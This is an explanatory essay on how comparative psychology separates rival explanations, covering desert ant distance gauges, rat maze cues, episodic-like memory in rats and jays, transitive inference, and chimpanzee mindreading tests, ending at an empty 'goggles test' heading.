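The errors in all three altered groups exceeded the stride hypothesis's predictions by about 17% of the normal distance. Optic flow could explain the difference. Stilts raise an ant's eyes, so the ground appears to move past more slowly and the ant should run further. Stumps have the opposite effect. Wittlinger and his colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because they had calculated from Ronacher and Wehner's data that flow contributed less than 8%, and because they had chosen sand too fine for the ants to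 see the grains.

They also doubted that ants literally count their steps, so they called the gauge a *stride integrator*. Its input might come from sensors in the legs or from the nerve signals that drive walking. Either input would produce the same errors in ants on stilts.

### What a distorted cue can show

When an experimenter removes a cue that an animal normally uses, the animal may still succeed by using other cues. If it fails, the reason may be that the procedure upset it. A distorted cue is still available but gives the wrong value, so a hypothesis about how the animal uses it predicts an error of a particular size and direction.

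On the way home, the ants went too far on stilts and not far enough on stumps, but they got the distance right when they had also made the outward trip on the altered legs. Confusion would not produce that pattern. It is strong evidence for a stride gauge, even without a complete list of rival explanations, because it fits such a specific prediction. Hans's 20 taps for a questioner who had asked for 13 were strong evidence for the same reason. The ants' success in the dark was much weaker evidence for a stride gauge, because any gauge that doesn't need light would have worked as well.

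Distorting a cue is also more informative than removing it when the behaviour doesn't change. The ants in the narrow channels could see the striped walls move past quickly, yet they walked the usual distance. If they had used that flow even a little, they should have stopped slightly early. An ant in the dark might have switched to another way of measuring distance because it couldn't see the flow.

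An experimenter can sometimes use the size of an error to estimate how much weight an animal gives a cue. If the animal averages two gauges and gives one a weight of 0.4, a 10-metre error in that gauge should move its search by 4 metres. This assumes that the animal keeps averaging when the gauges disagree. It might instead give less weight to the gauge that seems wrong. The small errors on the moving floor would then understate how much flow matters when both gauges agree.

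### Ants that travel without walking

Seidl and colleagues tried to separate the ants' ways of measuring distance by moving them without letting them walk. Some ants slid down a slippery striped channel. Others rode over stripes on a small trolley, with the body wedged in the tip of a pipette and the head at its natural angle. After five rides totalling 20 metres, the ants still searched close to the release point. Seidl and colleagues concluded that optic flow contributes only when an ant is walking. They did not think the ants were merely confused, because the ants picked up food and searched over the normal range.

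Ten years later, Pfeffer and Wittlinger (2016), in *Optic flow odometry operates independently of stride integration in carried ants*, found that ants can measure distance by optic flow alone. They studied *Cataglyphis bicolor*, whose colonies each occupy several nests. Experienced foragers carry other workers between the nests, and the carried ant stays curled up and takes no steps. If the two are separated during the trip, the carried ant has to find its own way back.

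The researchers joined two nests with a channel, separated each carrier from its passenger after 10 metres and put the passenger in a test channel. The 21 passengers with uncovered eyes first searched around the release point, presumably for the missing carrier. They then headed towards the original nest and searched again about 9.6 metres away. Another 26 passengers made both trips with the lower half of their eyes covered and searched only around the release point. A timer would have worked just as well with the eyes covered, so it cannot explain the difference. The ants could not use their stride gauge while being carried, so covering the lower half of their eyes left them with no way to measure the distance.

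A third group of passengers saw the ground on the way out but had their eyes covered before the walk back. They could use their legs normally, yet they too stayed around the release point. Apparently, the ants could not use their stride gauge to walk back a distance they had measured by sight.

According to Pfeffer and Wittlinger, the idea that ants use optic flow "was abandoned" when researchers discovered the stride gauge. Ants could use both, however, so finding the stride gauge was not evidence against optic flow. The trolley experiments seemed to supply that evidence, but they relied on the assumption that an ant in a pipette would use its visual gauge if it could. Pfeffer and Wittlinger suggest that ants measure distance while being carried only when being carried is part of their natural behaviour. Seidl and colleagues had also used a different species, *Cataglyphis fortis*. Their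 data may be sound, but their conclusion about desert ants in general was wrong. They had even discussed older reports that carried ants knew roughly how far they had come.

### Two gauges in a walking ant

A carried ant has to rely on optic flow, but a walking forager might still ignore it. To test this, Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer (2018, *Two distance memories in desert ants*) covered the lower half of *fortis* foragers' eyes during different parts of a 10-metre trip.

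| Outward trip | Run home to first U-turn | After first U-turn | Centre of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | 10.75 m |
| Covered | Covered | Covered | 11.30 m |
| Covered | Uncovered | Uncovered | 9.80 m |
| Uncovered | Covered | Covered | 5.70 m |
| Uncovered | Covered | Uncovered | 15.80 m |

Covering the ants' eyes only on the way home cut the distance they ran almost in half. When the researchers then took the covers off at the first U-turn, the ants ran on for about another 8 metres, as they would if they still had an unused visual record of the outward trip. A change in covering between the two trips was not in itself the cause, since ants that wore covers only on the outward trip searched in about the right place. Anyone who compared only ants with uncovered eyes and ants with eyes covered throughout would have missed this effect and concluded that foragers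 do not use optic flow. Ronacher and Wehner had made much the same comparison, because their ten ants wore the covers in both directions.

These results are the best evidence in the series that an animal can do without a cue and still use it when it is available. Ants that set out without optic flow judge distance well by relying on their strides, but ants that set out with both cues seem to use both, and misjudge distance when they lose one halfway.

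How the two records combine is less clear. If the ants average them, the run of about 6 metres with covered eyes suggests a weight of 0.6 for strides and 0.4 for flow. But the second run of about 8 metres would need a weight of 0.8 for flow, so the weights would have to change with the situation. The larger record may instead dominate and make the smaller one run down faster. To fit the first run, the smaller record would have to run down about 1.7 times as fast as usual, which predicts a second run of 6 metres instead of about 8. Wolf and colleagues do not choose between these explanations.

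Two facts are hard to reconcile with this account. In an earlier experiment, Ronacher and Wehner also trained ants over stripes and sent them home over a plain white floor, which removed most of the flow on the way home only. Those ants went slightly too far, though on this account they should have stopped early. The 2018 channel also had a floor of fine grey sand, the same kind of surface that the stilts experiment had used to minimise flow. If covering the eyes worked by blocking flow, the ants must have been able to see some movement in that channel. That would make flow a more plausible explanation of the extra errors on stilts and stumps, though nobody seems to have tested this.

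### Rats and the sound of the floor

Psychologists who ran rats through mazes had faced the same problem decades earlier. In 1907 John Watson published a study of the role of kinaesthetic sensations, the feel of the body's own movements, in maze running. The *‘maze-running’ directory*, a bibliography by the writer Gwern, lists later studies that removed one source of information at a time. In 1917 Carr studied blind rats and rats without a sense of smell, and in 1933 Honzik studied maze learning without particular cues from inside or outside the maze.

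Walter Hunter's experiments of 1929 and 1930 show how hard it was to find a cue that rats could not replace. Gwern (2014), in *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, describes them using a 1935 textbook by Norman Maier and Theodore Schneirla. Hunter built a precisely machined maze and washed it every day to remove kinaesthetic cues and smells, but blinded rats without whiskers still learned it. He suspected they were listening to a steady noise from one side of the room, so he built another maze with the choices stacked vertically, at equal horizontal distances from any such noise. The research as a whole suggested that every sense could help and that rats used whatever combination of senses they had.

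Suppose a rat can learn a maze using sight, smell, touch or hearing alone. It will pass four separate tests that each remove one of these senses. If the experimenter concludes from each pass that the rat does not use the missing sense, the four results together imply that it uses none of them. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter has to remove several senses at once, or distort one while the others still work. Researchers who switch off parts of an artificial network face a similar problem, because the remaining parts may compensate.

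The physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known story about such an experiment in a 1974 speech. He said that in 1937 a man named Young tried to teach rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started, but the rats kept going to the door where the food had been the time before. Young made the doors look and feel alike, used chemicals to change the smell and covered the corridor to hide the room, but the rats could still tell which door it was. Finally he found that they were going by the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand. If he relaxed any of these precautions, the rats could again find the old door, so each cue must have been enough by itself.

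The details of the story are doubtful. Gwern found no matching study by a Young and concludes that Feynman was probably thinking of Quin Curtis, who wrote theses in 1931 and 1936 under John Shepard at the University of Michigan. Shepard's rats had learned mazes with up to 29 units, and he thought they did it by hearing their own feet resonate differently on different parts of the floor. Feynman complained that later researchers ignored the work. This is partly true, but Shepard published few of his results, and Maier and Schneirla's textbook did describe Curtis's attempt to eliminate the floor cue.

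Removing one cue is sometimes enough to show that an animal relies on it. Gwern quotes an account from Nicholas Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford, where rats seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart.

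## Making the simpler cue useless: memory for past events in rats

Ronacher and Wehner could block an ant's view of the ground with paint, but researchers cannot block an animal's sense of how old a memory is. If they suspect that an animal relies on this sense, they have to design a test in which it doesn't help. Psychologists used this approach to find out whether rats have *episodic memory*, the memory of particular events in one's own past.

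Episodic memory differs from *semantic memory*, which stores facts but not the occasions on which we learned them. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, imagines a rat about to press a lever that produced food the day before. The rat may know that pressing brings food without remembering that it ever pressed. When people recall an event, they often feel as if they are going back in time, but a rat can't report such a feeling. Crystal, in *Animal Models of Episodic Memory*, therefore sets the feeling aside and tests the narrower claim that the animal retrieves a memory of the specific earlier event at the moment of the test.

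The main rival explanation is that the animal judges *familiarity*. On this account, each event leaves a trace that fades with time, and an animal can learn to do one thing when the trace is strong and another when it is faint. Similarly, a person might guess a photograph's age from how yellow it is, without recalling the day it was taken.

### Scrub jays and fading traces

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In a 1998 experiment, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let them hide wax worms, which they prefer, on one side of a tray and peanuts on the other. Some of the jays had learned that worms go bad. According to Zentall, these jays searched for worms much more 4 hours after hiding them than 124 hours after.

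The jays might have forgotten the worms sooner than the peanuts. Clayton and Dickinson ruled this out with other jays, which always found fresh worms and kept looking for them after the long wait. India Environment Portal's *Flying high* describes a third group, whose worms the researchers removed. Those birds also switched to peanuts after 124 hours. The jays seemed to know what they had hidden, where, and when. Clayton and Dickinson called this *episodic-like* memory because they had tested only the memory's content.

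Knowing what happened, where and when does not require remembering the event. Zentall points out that he knows what was signed in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, though he was not there. An animal could also judge the "when" from familiarity, because a 4-hour-old memory trace is stronger than a 124-hour-old one. William Roberts and colleagues raised this objection to similar experiments on rats in 2008, but it applies equally to the jay experiments.

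Stephanie Babb and Jonathon Crystal had run some of those experiments in a maze with eight arms leading off a central hub. A rat found an unusual flavour of food in one arm, which refilled after a long delay but not a short one. The rats went back to that arm more often after the long delay. They also remembered which flavour they had found. When the experimenters paired chocolate with a drug that causes nausea during the delay, the rats stopped going back for chocolate but still went back for banana.

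In one version, the delays were 1 hour and 25 hours, so both tests came at the same time of day. The rats therefore couldn't rely on the time of the test, but they could still use the age of the memory. Roberts's group then tried to separate how long ago the rats had found the food from the time of day when they had found it. For some rats, the refill depended only on the time of day when they had first found the food, whatever the delay. Those rats never learned the rule, and Roberts concluded that rats know only how long ago something happened.

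Crystal (2011), in *Navigating the Interface Between Learning and Cognition*, gives another explanation. Animals often learn little about one cue when a more noticeable one is present. Rats that attended to the delay would have found that it predicted nothing consistently, and might never have learned about the time of day. Their failure with both cues available therefore left open whether they could use the time of day alone.

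### Four experiments with a constant delay

Wenyi Zhou and Crystal next made the delay the same in every session. *Episodic-Like Memory* (Zhou, 2009) describes the four experiments in detail. All four used the same 16 rats.

In the study phase, four of the eight arms were open. One held chocolate and the other three held ordinary chow, and the arms were chosen at random each day. About two minutes later, the rat returned with all eight arms open. The four new arms held chow, and the old chow arms were empty. For half the rats, the chocolate arm was refilled in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. For the other half it was the reverse. Each rat had one session a day.

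Zhou measured how often a rat revisited the chocolate arm within its first four choices. A rat choosing at random would do so with probability 1 − (7/8)⁴, or 0.41. The table gives the *t* statistic for each comparison. Dividing *t* by 4, the square root of the number of rats, gives the average difference in revisit rates divided by the standard deviation of that difference across rats.

| Experiment | Study and test | Revisit rates compared | *t* | Difference in standard deviations |
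|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 a.m. or 1 p.m., test 2 minutes later | Refill and no refill | 4.3 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 7 a.m., lights on six hours early | New session and usual afternoon | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| | | New session and usual morning | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 7 a.m. then 2 p.m., or 1 p.m. then 8 p.m. | Refill and no refill, first sessions | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| | | Refill and no refill, later sessions | 6.8 | 1.70 |
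| 4 | 1 p.m. then 2 p.m. | New session and usual 2 p.m. test | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| | | New session and usual 8 p.m. test | −0.7 | −0.18 |

In the first experiment, the rats returned to the chocolate arm more often when it was going to refill. They were not simply revisiting every arm, since 72% of their choices among the other seven were correct, compared with 46% expected by chance. The chocolate memory was two minutes old in both kinds of session, so the rats could not have used its familiarity or the time since the study phase to decide whether to return. They might instead have used an internal clock that tracks the time of day, or timed how long the lights in their room had been on, which was one hour in the morning and seven in the afternoon.

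The second experiment separated the daily body clock from light timing. The lights came on at midnight instead of 6 a.m., and the session took place at the usual 7 a.m. Rats using a body clock should have treated it as a morning session, because the clock takes days to adjust to a new schedule. Rats timing the lights should have treated it as an afternoon session, because the lights had been on for seven hours. The rats behaved as they usually did in the morning. This evidence against light timing is fairly good but not overwhelming, because each rat had only one such session. The rate of returning to the chocolate arm was therefore based on 16 yes-or-no results, which gives it a standard error of about 0.12.

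The rats still didn't need to remember when they had found the chocolate. The test came only two minutes after study, at practically the same time of day, so they could have remembered only the arm and then checked whether it was morning or afternoon during the test.

Zhou therefore lengthened the gap to seven hours. The study times stayed the same, but the tests now came at 2 p.m. and 8 p.m., hours at which the rats had never been tested. In the first session of each kind, before they could learn from the new tests, they again returned to the arm more often when it was going to refill. A rat relying on the current time of day would have had no trained response for either hour. If anything, it should have mistaken the 2 p.m. test for an ordinary afternoon session, because the old afternoon tests had come just after 1 p.m. That mistake would have worked against the result Zhou found.

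In the last experiment, the two hypotheses predicted opposite results. The rats found chocolate at 1 p.m., as in a late session, but were tested at 2 p.m., as in an early one. They went back to the chocolate site about as often as they normally did after a 1 p.m. study phase. This is the most convincing of the four results because the rats did not make their well-practised response to a 2 p.m. test. Familiarity, light timing and the time at test had all failed to explain the rats' choices, so something they had stored at the time of study was guiding them hours later.

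### Decisions made in advance

The rats need not have stored a memory of the event. A rat that found chocolate at 1 p.m. already had enough information to predict the refill. It could have formed an expectation that the arm would refill, or just a plan to return, and kept that for seven hours while forgetting everything about the meal. Alternatively, it could have learned to memorise the chocolate's location only at the time of day when doing so was useful. The 2024 review *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* raises the related objection that the rats may have been deliberately storing what they expected to need at the test.

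Zhou and Crystal tested part of this rival in 2011 by withholding one piece of information until just before the test. For some rats, the arm refilled in the morning if there was chocolate in the hub, and in the afternoon if there was none, so neither the time of day nor the state of the hub was enough alone. The rats still went back at the right times, both after two minutes and after an hour. They could not have settled on a definite plan at study, or skipped memorising the arm on certain days. But they could have made a conditional plan, such as "if there is chocolate in the hub, return to this arm". In discussing a later stage of the experiment, Crystal assumes that the rats planned to go back or not depending on the hub.

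An animal will find it much harder to plan an answer to a question it does not expect. In 2012 Zhou, Andrea Hohmann and Crystal taught ten rats to turn one way after finding food and the other way after finding none. The rats also foraged in other arms of the same maze, where turning was never part of the task. Then one day, straight after foraging, each rat came to the two turning arms and chose about as accurately as in training, although it had no reason to prepare an answer beforehand.

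A rat that has just eaten may turn left because of how it feels now. A further test with 15 rats makes this explanation less likely. The researchers temporarily numbed part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for episodic memory in people. The rats then did worse on the unexpected question after finding no food, but not on a matched version of the familiar task, also without food. If the rats had relied on hunger or an empty mouth in both tasks, numbing should have affected both. However, the unexpected question may have been harder, and so more sensitive to any disturbance of the brain.

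### When familiarity gives the wrong answer

Crystal's group then varied what the rats had to remember. In the *source memory* experiments, a rat found chocolate in one arm by itself, and an experimenter placed the rat in front of chocolate in another. Only the arm it had found by itself refilled. Sixteen rats learned to prefer that arm, and they could tell the two apart equally well after delays of up to two days, by which time their memory for the chow arms was gone. Since the rats ate both helpings of chocolate in the same study phase, familiarity would have done little to help them tell the arms apart. They could still have marked one arm as worth another visit while eating there, so these experiments are weaker evidence against the planning explanation.

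Another experiment made familiarity misleading instead of merely useless, much as moving stripes gave the ants a false reading of distance. Panoz-Brown and colleagues (2016) rewarded rats for choosing odours they had not yet met in a particular arena. A rat might smell strawberry in arena A, then strawberry followed by blueberry in arena B, and then face both odours back in arena A. Blueberry is correct because it is new there. But the rat smelled blueberry more recently, so a rat that avoids the more familiar odour will choose strawberry. Rats relying on familiarity would therefore score below 50%, but the rats scored 80%, with a standard error of 6 points. They scored 91% when avoiding the more familiar odour led to the correct choice, so familiarity may also have had some influence.

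This rules out any simple preference for the less familiar odour. But the rat could still be choosing the less familiar combination of odour and arena. "Blueberry in arena A" would be completely new, so the rat could pick it without recalling any particular visit. Crystal had already listed learning about such combinations as a rival explanation of the chocolate experiments.

The most recent experiments test for *replay*, in which an animal runs through a series of events in order. In *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat*, Sheridan and colleagues (2024) gave rats lists of 4 to 11 odours and trained them to choose the third from the end. Each odour appeared on only one list, so a rat could not learn which odours were usually correct. It also could not tell when a list would end. The trained rats then foraged under scented lids for the first time, and afterwards unexpectedly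 had to choose between the third-last odour and another. According to Zentall, every rat chose correctly.

A rat might pick out the third-last odour by learning how strong its memory trace usually is. Zentall thinks this unlikely, because the rats also succeeded when the researchers put a delay and another task between the odours and the test. This is a good reply if the rats had learned the strength of a fresh trace, but a weaker one if they had practised with the delay, because they could then have learned the strength of an older trace.

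### Association as the default

Any of these rivals could have been the default explanation, the one to believe until somebody disproved it. Animal researchers have traditionally chosen *associative learning*, in which an animal links one thing with another through experience. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had come before food, and a cat in a puzzle box repeats whatever movement last opened the door. Crystal accepts this convention, citing Morgan's canon. In his view, the simpler explanation should be judged by whether there is any result it cannot explain, not by how many experiments fit it, since decades of work on association were bound to produce many that do.

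The usual argument for this default is that association is simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Elliott Sober argues that simplicity makes a hypothesis more plausible only given background assumptions about the subject, so a reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis in one inquiry may be irrelevant in another. Simon Fitzpatrick adds that different kinds of simplicity often favour different hypotheses, and he rejects any "blanket bias towards endorsing lower explanations". Others, including Irina Meketa, ask for proof that the two explanations can be ranked by complexity.

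Morgan's canon does not clearly establish whether planning or episodic memory is the lower process in the rats. A rat that forms a plan at 1 p.m. and keeps it until 8 p.m. needs less memory of the past than one that recalls the meal, but it needs more foresight. Many psychologists consider planning for the future at least as advanced as episodic memory.

A better argument is that associative learning is extremely widespread among animals, so it is a good first guess for any species. Meketa replies that this may be circular. Suppose that 30 species pass a test that could be passed by either association or reasoning, and researchers credit all 30 results to association because it is the default. If they then cite those results as evidence that association is widespread, they are relying on the default to justify itself. The argument is not entirely circular, because conditioning experiments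 show association directly in a great many animals. But an animal that can form associations may also have other abilities, so showing that it can form them does not show which ability it used to pass the test.

Cecilia Heyes, who defends associative explanations with qualifications, and David Papineau have urged researchers to compare specific accounts of how an animal does a specific thing. They see little value in asking whether it has rationality in general. Mike Dacey goes further and calls association a "highly abstract filler term". Quite different processes could all fit the statement that A makes an animal think of B. On this view, a rat could form an association through an episodic memory, so the associative and episodic explanations wouldn't compete.

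Some researchers defend association as the default explanation by calling it the null hypothesis. William Bausman and Marta Halina object that the label does not justify this special treatment. In a statistical test, the null hypothesis attributes any difference between conditions to chance or other nuisance variation, and the design of the experiment lets researchers calculate how often such variation would produce the observed difference. The claim that a rat learned by association does not allow a similar calculation. Researchers who prefer that claim have to give reasons for it, as they would for any other.

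This objection seems right, so a default should not decide between two explanations that predict the same result. It can set the probability of a hypothesis before an experiment, but only if independent evidence supports that probability. The rats' behaviour at 2 p.m. in Zhou's last experiment counts against the use of current time, whichever hypothesis the reader favoured beforehand.

### Associative explanations built afterwards

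An associative account is also hard to eliminate because researchers can usually extend it to fit a new result. The best-documented case concerns *transitive inference*, the step from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C". *Transitive inference in animals* (Allen) describes the standard test. An animal sees five arbitrary symbols in neighbouring pairs and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. It then chooses between B and D, which it has never seen together. Rats, pigeons and monkeys choose B.

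Total reward cannot explain this choice, since B and D were each rewarded half the time. Two researchers therefore called it "unambiguous evidence for transitive inference". But other researchers had already proposed *value transfer*, in which a symbol gains some value from a better one that appears beside it. B appeared beside A, which was always rewarded, while D appeared only beside symbols that were rewarded less often.

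This idea explained the result and also led to a new prediction. Thomas Zentall and a colleague trained pigeons on two separate pairs, A with B and C with D. Choosing A always earned food, choosing C earned it half the time, and choosing B or D never did. The pigeons tended to prefer B to D, even though the pairs formed no order from which they could infer anything.

With seven symbols, A to G, researchers can test C against E. The immediate neighbours of both are rewarded equally often, so simple value transfer predicts no preference. Alan Bond and colleagues trained five birds from each of two jay species on the seven-symbol task, which took hundreds of exposures. Allen notes that a defender of association could explain a preference for C by saying that B gains value from A and then passes some of it on to C. He adds that one could extend this explanation to a series of any length, "to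 the point of implausibility", though people will disagree about where that point is.

Suppose that A is worth 1, that B to F are each worth 0.5 from their own rewards, and that every symbol gains a fifth of the value of the better symbol in its pair. If only value from direct rewards transfers, C and E are both worth 0.6. If transferred value passes on too, as the extended account proposes, B is worth 0.7, C 0.64, D 0.628 and E 0.6256. C now beats E, but by only 0.014, a fifth of B's lead over D. The extended account therefore predicts a much weaker preference in the middle of the series. It would be a serious rival to reasoning if a researcher wrote this prediction down before the experiment, but choosing the fraction afterwards to fit the result would show very little.

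Crystal used a calculation in this way to challenge a claim about monkeys. Michael Beran and colleagues let two monkeys skip difficult trials, and argued that skipping showed awareness of uncertainty because it earned no reward. But a wrong answer brought a 20-second wait, which skipping avoided. Crystal and Allison Foote simulated the task and found that a moderate amount of skipping produced the most food per minute. They had identified a specific reward that the experimenters had overlooked, rather than just suggesting that learning might somehow be responsible.

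Transitive choices may also have more than one source. A small artificial neural network that learned only by correcting its errors came to choose B over D, though its makers knew of no such network that could also handle a version with three symbols at a time. Jeffery Dusek and Howard Eichenbaum found that rats with damage to the hippocampus could learn the pairs but not reliably choose B over D. If the values learned with the pairs were enough to produce that choice, it is hard to see why the damage would impair it. Allen concludes that the answer to whether animals reason or associate here may be "both".

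### Two models of a caching bird

Researchers can make both sides of such a dispute more precise by writing each explanation as a computer program. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe an example from work on food-hiding birds in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. Scrub jays often move their food to a new hiding place later if other birds watched them hide it. They may expect the onlookers to remember the place and steal from it, or they may have learned to associate company with theft. Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a simulated bird in which company raised stress, and stress made it hide and re-hide food more often. The simulated bird neither expected theft nor associated company with it, but its behaviour matched that of real birds. This gave researchers a third explanation that they had not been considering.

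Johanni Brea and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Clayton and Dickinson's question. They translated laboratory experiments on jays and other food-hiding birds into a form that a neural network could take as input, and built two kinds of model. One replayed past experiences of hiding food. The other, which they called *plastic caching*, linked places and times with states such as hunger. It kept track of what the bird had hidden, where and when, but never replayed the event. Both models matched the behaviour of the real birds.

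The associative model's success shows that mental time travel is not needed to explain those experiments, including ones that researchers had taken as evidence for it. The replay model's success means that the experiments are not evidence against it either. To choose between the two models, researchers would have to give the birds a test on which the models behave differently. An unexpected question is an obvious candidate, because a bird that replays an event might recover a detail that had no connection with food or hunger when the event happened.

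## When a rival predicts the same results: what chimpanzees know of others' minds

Brea's two models of a caching bird matched the same experiments, but a new test could still tell them apart. Some psychologists doubt that any ordinary test can show whether an animal is *mindreading*, which means using information about another individual's mental states to predict its behaviour. Suppose a chimpanzee leaves food alone after a stronger chimpanzee has looked at it. The weaker chimpanzee would make this choice if it understood that the stronger one had seen the food, but also if it had learned that stronger chimpanzees take food that was in front of their open eyes.

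David Premack and Guy Woodruff began the debate in 1978 by asking whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind". *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) explains what it would take for a chimpanzee to have the concept "see". Heyes imagines a chimpanzee, Al, who judges that another chimpanzee, Bert, can see a predator because it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing blocks his view. Al relies on these signs, but he treats Bert's seeing as something separate from them that explains why Bert runs away.

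### Begging from people who cannot see

In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published tests of seven young chimpanzees that begged for food from their caretakers by gesturing. In each trial, a chimpanzee met two familiar caretakers, only one of whom could see it. When one caretaker faced the chimpanzees and the other had her back turned, they begged from the one facing them from the start. But they showed no preference between a person with a bucket over her head and one holding a bucket on her shoulder, or between a person with a blindfold over her eyes and one with a blindfold over her mouth.

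Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, points out that the chimpanzees usually learned to choose correctly within 4 to 20 trials. He concluded from how they behaved each time the task changed that their choices fitted a model in which they treated postures, faces and eyes as signs of who would hand over food and had no concept of seeing.

*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Two chimpanzees learned to take advice from a person who had been in the room when food was hidden, rather than from one who had been outside. The experimenters then kept both people in the room but put a bag over one person's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the advice of the person without the bag. But they chose at random in the first five trials, so they may simply have learned a second cue during the test.

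Yet Povinelli's chimpanzees seemed to know a lot about looking. They followed people's gaze, and where they looked depended on whether a barrier was opaque or transparent. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, suggests that the begging task itself caused some of the failures. Chimpanzees rarely have to choose between two people to beg from, and Povinelli's needed hundreds of training trials to learn that they had to. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello avoided this training by presenting one person at a time and comparing how much the animals gestured. Halina cites their study as evidence that chimpanzees are more sensitive to seeing than Povinelli and Eddy had found, while Povinelli cites it as confirming some of his key findings.

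### Competing for food

Brian Hare, Call and Tomasello thought that begging tests were unnatural because chimpanzees usually compete for food that one animal can keep for itself. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The dominant took nearly everything it could see and reach. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, the subordinate went for that piece much more often than for the one both could see. It did so even when it had to choose before the dominant entered, so it was not just avoiding the food the dominant was approaching.

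Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then tested whether subordinates remember what a dominant has seen. The experimenters hid fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth bags, where the dominant could not see it once it was in place. The subordinate always watched the hiding, while the dominant watched in some trials and sat behind a closed door in others. In further trials, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, and the experimenters then moved it behind the other with the dominant's door either open or closed. The experiment used nine subordinates in 33 pairs, with 16 trials per pair.

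In a second experiment, eight subordinates had eight trials each. A dominant always watched the food being hidden, but in half the trials the experimenters then replaced that dominant with one that had not watched. In both experiments, the dominant stayed behind a closed door until the subordinate touched the floor of the middle cage.

In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the predicted direction, if the dominant's information had no effect. The counts exclude subordinates that scored the same in both conditions.

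| Trials compared | Food the subordinate obtained | Trials in which the subordinate never left its cage |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant missed the hiding, or saw it | More when missed, 8 of 8 animals, *p* < 0.01 | Fewer when missed, *p* < 0.05 |
| Dominant missed the move, or saw it | More when missed, 8 of 8 animals, *p* < 0.01 | Fewer when missed, 4 of 4 animals, *p* = 0.063 |
| New dominant, or the one that had watched | More with the new one, 7 of 7 animals, *p* < 0.01 | Not scored this way |

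The results in the middle column depend partly on the dominants' behaviour, so they aren't decisive. Heyes points out that a dominant that knows where the food is may reach it faster and deter the subordinate, which would then obtain less food even if it had no idea what the dominant knew. The last column avoids this problem because the subordinate decided whether to come out while the dominant was still shut in. Those results go in the same direction but are weaker. For the moved food, only four animals differed between conditions, and with four animals *p* cannot be lower than 0.063.

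Hare and colleagues also considered whether subordinates had held back because the dominant looked threatening while it watched the food being hidden. That could explain the first comparison, but in the second, the dominant watched the initial hiding in both kinds of trial. It might still have claimed a spot by staring at it. The researchers had tested this in the 2000 study by hiding food where only the dominant could see it. The subordinates chose between the barriers at random, so the dominant's behaviour seemed neither to attract them nor to keep them away.

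The chimpanzees failed a third experiment, in which the researchers hid two pieces of food and the dominant knew the location of only one. The subordinates did not clearly prefer the other piece. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the task, because many dominants had started to follow the subordinate to whichever bag it approached. If a dominant does that, what it has seen makes little difference to which piece the subordinate should choose. The explanation has some support because the researchers had recorded this behaviour, but the dominants did it in only 34% of trials.

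When chimpanzees fail one task and pass another, the results don't show which difference between the tasks mattered. The competition tests differed from the begging tests in the partner, the animal's reason for acting and the amount of training. Hare and colleagues emphasised competition, but Povinelli's chimpanzees had passed several cooperative tests involving gaze. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when a cooperative human partner had not seen where it went. Apes therefore don't need competition to respond to what others have seen. The training in the begging tests, or the need to choose between two people, may have mattered more. Povinelli's laboratory also had trouble repeating the 2000 results, and the original researchers later found that the distance between the pieces of food mattered.

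### The logical problem

Even perfect results would not have satisfied Povinelli by then. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that no experiment of this type could be evidence for mindreading, including Povinelli's own begging tests. Philosophers call their objection the *logical problem*. In Halina's reconstruction, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal cannot observe another's seeing directly. It has to infer it from observable signs, such as open eyes and a clear line between them and the food.
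2. To pass a test by mindreading, the animal must know that these signs mean the other sees the food, and that an individual who sees food will take it.
3. An animal that knows both of these things can also work out that an individual showing the signs will take the food.
4. An animal with only this last rule, and no idea of seeing, would make the same choices.
5. Therefore, passing the test does not favour mindreading over the rule.

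In the ant experiments, researchers could cover the eyes and leave the legs working. They can't separate mindreading from this rule in the same way, because both depend on the same signs. If researchers remove the signs, a mindreader can't infer what the other sees either.

Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, calls a behaviour-reading hypothesis *complementary* if it relies on exactly the observations that a mindreader would use. For example, a child may notice that her dog's eyes are open and that nothing blocks its view of a bone, infer that the dog sees the bone, and predict that the dog will chase it. The complementary hypothesis is that she predicts the chase directly from the open eyes and clear view. Other behaviour-reading hypotheses are easier to test. An ordinary control could count against the idea that subordinate chimpanzees avoided threatening looks, for instance.

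Another control of the same type doesn't remove the complementary rule. In Povinelli and Vonk's example, the experiment with two dominants, a subordinate might think that Joe saw the food being hidden but Mary did not. It might equally follow the rule that an individual who was present and facing the food will go for it, and one who was absent will not. A more elaborate control would give the subordinate a more elaborate set of signs, but the rule could include those too, so Povinelli and Vonk see no end to such controls.

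But a mindreader can predict what others will do when a new sign is present as soon as it learns that the sign goes with seeing. An animal without the concept of seeing would have to learn what others do when the sign is present, inherit the rule, or generalise from something similar. An experimenter might therefore separate the two hypotheses by controlling what the animal has had a chance to learn.

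### The goggles test

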